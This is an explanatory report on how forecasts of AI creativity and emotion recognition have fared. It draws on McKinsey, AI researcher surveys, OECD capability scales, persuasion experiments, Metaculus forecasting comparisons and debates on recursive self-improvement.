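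In 2017 McKinsey expected AI to sense emotions 11 years before it matched people's creativity, but in its 2023 revision it expected AI to match people's creativity seven years before it could sense emotions. The arrival of models that could write poems and stories changed the experts' view of creative work much more than their view of emotion sensing.

McKinsey also estimated in 2023 that AI would match the top quarter of people before 2040 in every ability on its chart, in some cases 40 years earlier than experts had previously thought. In a Deseret News column, Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reads the chart as moving this date 20 to 25 years earlier, to around the mid-2030s, for creativity and for emotional sensing and reasoning.

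If Orrell's reading is right, McKinsey's experts had also changed their minds about how long AI would take to get from average to very good. For sensing, they moved the median date 7 years earlier and the top-quarter date at least 20 years earlier, so the expected time between the two shrank by at least 13 years. The evidence on creativity does not show such fast progress so far. Models beat the average person on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) in 2023, but models released up to June 2025 still scored below the average for the top quarter of people.

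McKinsey's later work sounds more cautious about emotions. *Agents, robots, and us* estimates that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up about 57% of US work hours. But LatestLY's *AI-powered automation will change work but people remain indispensable* quotes a McKinsey report, apparently the same one, as saying that work that relies heavily on social and emotional skills remains "largely beyond the reach of automation". Examples include a teacher interpreting students' cues and a salesperson sensing a client's hesitation.

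Both examples depend on emotional sensing, which McKinsey had expected AI to do as well as the median person by about 2030. The two positions are compatible if emotional sensing is only one part of the job, since a system could notice a client's hesitation and still be unable to respond usefully in person. But McKinsey would now disagree with a reader who took the 2030 date as a forecast for teaching or sales.

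### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers have asked about more specific achievements, such as writing a bestselling novel or a hit song. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in California, led surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and another team ran one in 2019.

In the 2016 survey, the published median forecast was 2049 for AI writing a book good enough for the New York Times bestseller list, and about 2027 for a song good enough for the American Top 40. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the 2019 survey, gives 2034 for the bestseller and says respondents were also more optimistic about the song. It lists the 2016 forecast for the bestseller as 2059 rather than 2049, perhaps because it combined the answers differently. Researchers' forecast for the bestseller therefore became 15 or 25 years earlier between the two surveys, depending on which 2016 figure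 is used. This change came before the release of GPT-3, though advances in language models may explain it, according to the report.

In one comparison in the same report, the expected date for AI that beats people at every task moved later, from 2062 to 2076, so the researchers had not become more optimistic about everything.

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey, run in autumn 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. For each of 39 tasks, about 250 people gave estimates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast.

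A task counted as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. By that definition, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician such as Taylor Swift.

The 2023 survey repeated every task from 2016, including the bestseller and the Top 40 song. Neither is among the six tasks that Grace and colleagues list as more than ten years away, so the typical expectation in 2023 was that both would be feasible by about 2033.

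#### How wording changed the dates

Researchers gave very different dates depending on how the survey put the question. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the years by which an achievement would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and asked the other half how likely the achievement was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents asked the first way put a 50% chance 17 years away, and those asked the second way put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues combined the answers with equal weight.

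That comparison is about AI in general, and the effect on the bestseller forecast may be smaller or larger. If it were similar, a combined estimate of ten years could come from one group estimating about seven years and another about 13.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecasts even more. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do all tasks better than people, the 50% date was 2047. When they asked about all occupations, it was 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. Part of the difference may come from what respondents pictured. Before answering about all occupations, they considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated.

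Those answers also indicate what researchers thought was difficult. Computing and mathematical jobs came up most often, with 91 answers, compared with 39 for the category that includes arts, design and entertainment.

#### What happened next

The clearest error was in mathematics. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems, and 22 years to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. OpenAI's model proved the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, less than three years after the survey.

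The researchers gave a 50% chance of success by 2050, so one early result would not prove their forecast unreasonable. But several major problems were solved within months of each other, which is much harder to reconcile with it. The researchers were also wrong about the order, since they expected a convincing pop song more than 20 years before a major proof.

The song forecasts have done better. The AI-made hit "Rubberz" missed the Top 40 in 2026, but the 2016 estimate that AI would produce a Top 40 song in about 2027 still looks close. The 2028 forecast is harder to judge, because Deezer did not ask fans in its listening survey whether a song was by their favourite artist.

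No fully AI-written book is known to have made the New York Times list. But the forecast concerns a book good enough to make the list, and sales also depend on the publisher's marketing and the author's reputation. An AI model might already be able to write such a book, even if nobody has published one.

### The OECD's scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, rate what AI can do now. They have five-level scales for nine abilities. Level 1 covers what AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do. The table summarises the OECD's descriptions of the upper levels of two of the scales.

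| Level | Social interaction | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Interprets body language, infers what people intend and takes part in basic emotional exchanges | Produces work that is valuable, new and surprising, and combines ideas from different fields |
| 4 | Understands how strong an emotion is and how it affects behaviour, and recognises people's motives | Improves its work through repeated attempts, suits it to the occasion and is as creative as the general population |
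| 5 | Fits into any social setting, with deep emotional understanding, and anticipates problems | Decides for itself what to make, criticises its own work and introduces new styles or ideas, like a world-class creator |

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts AI at level 2 for social interaction and level 3 for creativity. These ratings apply to the most advanced systems of November 2024. To reach a level, a system had to show most of that level's abilities consistently and reliably.

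Neither number measures how well a chatbot recognises emotion or writes stories. GPT-4o got level 2 for social interaction because it remembered conversations well but had no body, no sense of identity and limited perception of other people. Sony's robot dog AIBO also got level 2, since it has a body and some identity but solves social problems less well. A model that read every facial expression perfectly could still miss the higher levels if it had no body.

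The OECD rated the best AI system of any kind at level 3 for creativity and gave AlphaZero as its example. But it rated typical LLMs at level 2 because their outputs were useful and occasionally new.

That places LLMs two levels below the creativity of the general population, although some had outscored most people on the DAT. These results are compatible because level 4 describes how a system works and how well it suits its output to an occasion, which the DAT does not measure. The OECD's examples of level 4 include a wedding speech that connects events in a couple's lives with humour and tact. Whether an LLM could do this would depend partly on what the user told it about the couple.

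#### The claim about advancing human thought

According to the OECD, LLMs seemed unable to advance human thought because they depended on text that people wrote. This reasoning implied that a larger model built the same way would have the same limit.

The 2026 proofs count against the forecast because they gave mathematicians knowledge that nobody had before. It is less certain that they have transformed how mathematicians think, which is the OECD's stronger requirement.

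The premise of the argument has also weakened, because LLMs now learn partly from their own attempts at checkable tasks, much as AlphaZero did.

Even so, the models that produced the proofs would probably not reach level 5. That level requires a system to choose its projects based on its own goals, and people chose these problems. The OECD's definition combines the quality of a work with the independence of its creator, so a system could match the work of a world-class creator and still receive a lower rating. One of the level 5 examples, a critically acclaimed autobiography, also assumes the author has a life to write about.

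### From ratings to jobs

In 2026 the OECD used its scales to estimate which jobs AI is most likely to affect. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the level of each ability that an occupation requires with the level AI has reached. In the resulting AI Capability Gap index, a smaller gap means an occupation is more exposed. The OECD intends the index to help assess effects on work over the next five to ten years.

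The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* had already sketched the method, using the example of a teacher adapting lessons to students' different needs and interests. The OECD tentatively judged that this task requires level 5 for language, level 5 for social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. AI's published ratings are 3, 2 and 2, so it falls short by 2, 3 and 2 levels. Simply adding these shortfalls gives a gap of 7 for the task. The OECD proposed asking people who know each job to make such judgements, then using AI and statistics to extend them to the tens of thousands of tasks in occupational databases.

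In this example, the teacher's gap would fall from 7 to 6 if AI had reached level 3 for social interaction, with no change in the job. Because ratings are whole numbers, a small disagreement among experts about whether AI has reached a level can change the gap for every occupation that needs the ability. The ratings published in 2025 describe the AI of late 2024, and AI is improving quickly, so an index that used them unchanged would overstate the gaps.

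According to an OECD index of about 900 occupations, those closest to current AI capabilities involve routine information processing and administration. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reports that the gap has "effectively closed" for office and administrative support workers, such as billing clerks and data entry keyers.

One study, based on experts' judgements and occupational data from O*NET, concluded that the occupations furthest from current AI require interpersonal understanding, judgement of context, complex decisions and responsibility. Frey and Osborne reached a similar view of social jobs in 2013 using the same kinds of evidence. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both studies asked experts what AI lacks and then looked for jobs that need it. Neither measured how well AI does the work of a social worker or a nurse.

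The OECD does not list creativity, one of Frey and Osborne's three obstacles, among the requirements furthest from AI. This fits McKinsey's 2023 revision, which brought its forecast for creativity forward by more years than its forecast for any of the social and emotional abilities.

### Which way the forecasts were wrong

Forecasts about creativity made between 2013 and 2023 were mostly too late, with the song forecast as the main exception. Frey and Osborne expected creative jobs to stay beyond the reach of automation for decades. McKinsey's 2017 date for AI to match the average person was about 25 years too late, judging by the divergent thinking tests. The 2023 survey was more than 20 years too late on mathematics.

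Older forecasts, made before the necessary methods existed, were far too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that one would write music that critics valued. Quanta Magazine dates the theorem to 2026, nearly 60 years after their deadline. Many forecasters later became too pessimistic, shortly before the methods started to work.

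The record of forecasts about emotion is more mixed and depends on how the ability is defined. In 2017, McKinsey forecast emotional sensing for 2037, which was too late if reading emotions from photographs of eyes counts. For natural video and speech, it is unclear whether 2037 or the revised date of 2030 is too early or too late, because there are no human scores for comparison.

Some forecasts about emotion recognition were too optimistic. Schuller and Schuller described human parity as partly met or imminent, but eight years later benchmarks still do not show it on natural recordings.

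The dates of the forecasts also bias this record. If AI has already reached a goal forecast for 2030 or 2050, the forecast was too late, but nobody can yet show that a forecast for those years was too early. As of December 2026, forecasts with future dates can therefore only be shown to have been too pessimistic. The song due by 2028, emotional sensing due in about 2030 and the bestseller due by about 2033 could still prove too optimistic.

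## What a remaining gap implies for capability forecasts

Frey and Osborne rated creative and social jobs as safe from automation because computers lacked the skills those jobs require. Many people still reason this way and expect slow progress because AI reads emotions badly or writes predictable stories. Two arguments support this forecast. A missing skill may hold up everything that depends on it (the bottleneck argument), and uneven ability may mean that AI is far from general intelligence (the generality argument). There are also three reasons to discount a gap. The achievement being forecast may not need the skill (relevance), AI may do the task another way (substitution), or part of the gap may come from the test itself (measurement).

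### The bottleneck argument

If every part of a job is necessary, the slowest part limits how fast the whole job can go. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. The other 20 hours go on calming upset clients, which a person still does at the old speed. The job now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, so it has become 3.6 times faster rather than ten. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

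speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it makes that share.

| Share that AI speeds up | Whole job, if AI does its share ten times faster | Whole job, if AI does its share instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The share of the job that isn't automated matters more as AI gets faster. Raising the automated share from 95% to 99% makes the job a third faster in the middle column and five times as fast in the last one.

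The sum assumes that the job keeps the same parts, but a firm may drop the part that AI can't do if its customers accept that. For example, cash machines took over many bank withdrawals without offering the personal contact that a teller did.

Real workplaces may not fit this calculation for other reasons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. But METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside the company and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because of AI.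 Claude presumably also speeds up work that people lead.

Some researchers doubt the estimate. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions two objections: Anthropic removed a lot of data from METR's public report, and its spending on computing is growing faster than its models' abilities.

The bottleneck argument is strongest for forecasts that AI will do a whole job without people. Suppose a job needs five skills, and AI has an 80% chance of mastering each by 2030. If the skills develop independently, the chance that AI masters all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The same general advances probably improve several skills at once, which would put the true chance between 33% and 80%. A forecaster who looks only at what AI does best will be too optimistic about the whole job.

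### The relevance argument

A missing skill delays only the achievements that require it. OpenAI's agents did not need to recognise emotions to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and a system that designs better AI models may not need to either. Engineers can check much of that design work automatically, for example by measuring how well a new model predicts text it has not seen. Low scores on emotion benchmarks are therefore poor evidence about when AI will automate AI research.

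A gap in creativity is harder to dismiss, because research depends on good ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He adds that AI research needs them even less than mathematics does, because AI companies mainly care whether a method works, while mathematicians prove theorems largely to understand something.

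His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's LLMs. Many researchers already knew its central idea, attention. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, who works in AI, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, one of the field's most important advances mostly required combining known ideas, which AI already does well in mathematics.

The reply is most convincing where each attempt takes little compute. Checking a proof takes little, but testing a new training method can mean training a model, so researchers cannot test thousands of poor ideas. They have to choose good ones, and the newest models did no better than chance on the test of choosing between research proposals. Weak creative judgement could therefore slow AI research in a way that weak emotion recognition would not.

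### The substitution argument

AI may also succeed at a social task with a different skill from the one people use. The best evidence comes from persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers four experiments with 6,923 people and six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, usually for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people compared with the control chat, and how much further AI moved them.

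| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. During coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. They improved so little that it could have been due to chance.

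AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per chat to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

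AI did not have to recognise emotions better than people to out-persuade them. In 71% of the chats where humans did the persuading, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. Those chats were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Claude's increase was more than three times the canvassers', but the ratio of total donations would be smaller because some people give without persuasion.

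The experiments may overstate AI's advantage over human canvassers, who usually work face to face but here had to type to strangers. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither effect on giving was detectable.

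AI may be making a similar substitution when it predicts world events. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes AI's judgement as generally worse than people's. But an LLM can do in half an hour the research that would take the author a week, and it can base nearly every step on historical frequencies instead of intuition.

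It is harder to compensate for poor emotion recognition with other abilities when the task is to notice what somebody feels. A nurse who misses a patient's distress can't make up for it by knowing more facts. But a hospital could use heart monitors, or ask patients more often how they feel. Forecasters should therefore ask what a job has to achieve before they treat emotion recognition as essential to it.

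### The generality argument

An AI model that solves famous mathematical problems but misreads faces seems to lack something that people have. Whether this disqualifies it from being called generally intelligent depends on the definition. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, uses "superintelligence" for two different kinds of system:

- A system that can fully automate AI research and development. It needs no social skill, and only as much creativity as the research requires.
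- A system that can do all digital tasks. These include counselling by video call, negotiating by email and writing novels, so it needs both social and creative skill.

A gap in emotion recognition counts against the claim that AI can already do all digital tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about automated research. thezvi puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

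Uneven ability is weaker evidence about how long a gap will last. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel recalls asking Sanderson three years earlier whether an AI model that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be generally intelligent. Sanderson replied that it would be just another benchmark. He was right, since AI models reached that standard in 2025 and still could not do many ordinary jobs. Their strength in mathematics did not make them generally capable, and a weakness in one area need not hold back the others.

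Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He adds that it does almost everything much better than GPT-3, from 2020. A system's weakest abilities can improve quickly even while they lag behind its strongest, so we can't use the size of that gap to predict when the weakest will be good enough.

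### The measurement argument

Because annotators disagree about emotions, neither people nor models are likely to score 100% on an emotion benchmark. Part of the gap to a perfect score may therefore never close, which would make a perfect score a poor milestone for forecasts.

Disputed labels also make trends hard to interpret. If the best score rises from 60% to 70%, 78% and then 80%, progress may have stalled, or models may have reached the highest score the test allows. Only a comparison with human scores can show which. But if people score 80% and the best model scores 50% on the same clips, the gap is real even though the labels are disputed.

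Disagreement among readers makes a gap look smaller in preference tests. If half of readers are careful and prefer the human story 90% of the time, while the other half choose at random, the human story wins 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of comparisons. If one study used trained writers as judges and the next used general readers, AI would seem to be catching up even if its writing had not changed.

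### How quickly a gap can close

Forecasting world events avoids disputed labels, because the event settles the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares ten of its professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting systems, or bots. It combines each group's predictions into a team forecast. In the spring 2026 round, the teams answered 99 shared questions, and the bots qualified for their team on different ones. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

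100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the professionals gave that outcome 80%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 65%.

| Period | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
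| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given |

By mid-2025, the professionals had led four times in a row, and their lead had grown from 11 points to 20. Less than a year later it was almost gone, although it would have been reasonable to expect it to last for years. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the remaining 0.26 points could easily be due to chance.

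Predictions of when AI would close this gap had varied widely. The election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future*). In February 2026, during a tournament that would end almost level, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who extend trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

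Other comparisons suggest that the gap has shrunk. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But in the summer comparison, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus questions are all short-term.

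The series is not perfectly consistent, because in early 2025 Metaculus changed how it chose the bot team and began to include numeric and multiple-choice questions. These changes cannot explain the later fall from 20 points to about one. A larger field may explain a little of the fall, since the ten best bots came from 96 entrants in spring 2025 and 274 in summer 2026.

Even a perfect series would be only one case, and forecasting has advantages that emotion recognition and fiction lack. Developers can give a bot only the information that was available before a past event, compare its forecast with what happened and adjust the bot. They can't do this with the feelings of strangers in a video, because the strangers never reported what they felt. Accurate forecasts also earn money directly. Hindustan Times mentions a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a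 market where people bet on events.

The case also gets attention because the gap closed. Over roughly the same period, competition scores for tracking emotion in video stayed flat. To estimate how often a stable-looking gap closes within a year or two, researchers would have to list many gaps in advance and count how many close.

### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted very different dates for when AI would outperform human experts. They disagreed mainly about how quickly AI can improve itself, a question that has little to do with emotion or creativity.

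Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. His essay of 13 November argues for a much earlier date in four steps:

1. AI went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.
2. AI research resembles the parts of mathematics at which AI does best, because many of its problems are well defined and easy to check.
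3. AI will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
4. Automated research will then pack many years of progress into one, so AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

The first three steps do not depend on emotion recognition, and Patel sets the creativity gap aside with his reply to Ord. The fourth step depends on both skills, because "every field" includes psychotherapy and literature. Patel expects progress there because better learning methods spread from one field to others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it now also generates images. They first developed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on high school mathematics and simple coding.

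Patel also discusses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into something a developer can measure. He answers that general ability has good measures, such as how fast an AI model masters a video game it has never seen. His answer is reasonable for AI research, but the objection is stronger for emotion recognition, where researchers don't agree on what to measure. A company could improve its models' general ability and still not know whether they recognize emotions better.

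Erdil expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises Erdil's position as a chance of about 20% that AI becomes more competent than any human expert before 2029, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In the conversation, Erdil puts the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps making AI research more efficient without more computing power or new real-world data, at 10% to 20% over the next three years. He considers the evidence for this feedback loop too weak to justify a higher figure. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%.

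A better score on an emotion benchmark should barely change Patel's or Erdil's near-term forecasts. It could matter more for Erdil's 2040 date for full automation, since that would have to include jobs such as nursing.

### Turning a gap into a probability

Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025) links to a question about whether any AI system will beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030. In late 2025, forecasters gave this a 91% chance. The question specifies an ability, a human baseline and a date, but "beat" is a weak threshold. If bots and professionals were equally good and met in three tournaments a year, the bots would have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of winning at least one in a given year by luck alone.

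The following procedure avoids that problem. The example is a forecast about emotion recognition in everyday video.

1. Name the ability. Here it is agreeing with a panel of onlookers about the emotion in unscripted clips with sound. Recovering what the people in the clips felt would be a different and harder task.
2. Name the human baseline. A suitable one is the average score of trained people who label the same clips but did not help to choose the official labels.
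3. Find the trend on a fixed test. The closest series was flat from 2024 to 2026 and has no human score.
4. Set a threshold and a date. For example, one AI model must score at least as high as the human average on two separate sets of 1,000 new clips by the end of 2028.
5. State a probability, and separate the chance that AI has the ability from the chance that somebody shows it.

In this example, a reasonable estimate is that a model would have about an 80% chance of passing if researchers ran the test. AI matched the average person on photographs of eyes in 2024 and on acted voices in 2025, and people agree with each other so little about natural recordings that the human average will probably be low. The flat series and the models' poor results on viewers' faces are reasons not to go higher. If there is a 60% chance that researchers run such a test and publish the result by then, the chance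 of a published pass is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. A human score far above that of today's best models would be a good reason to lower both figures.
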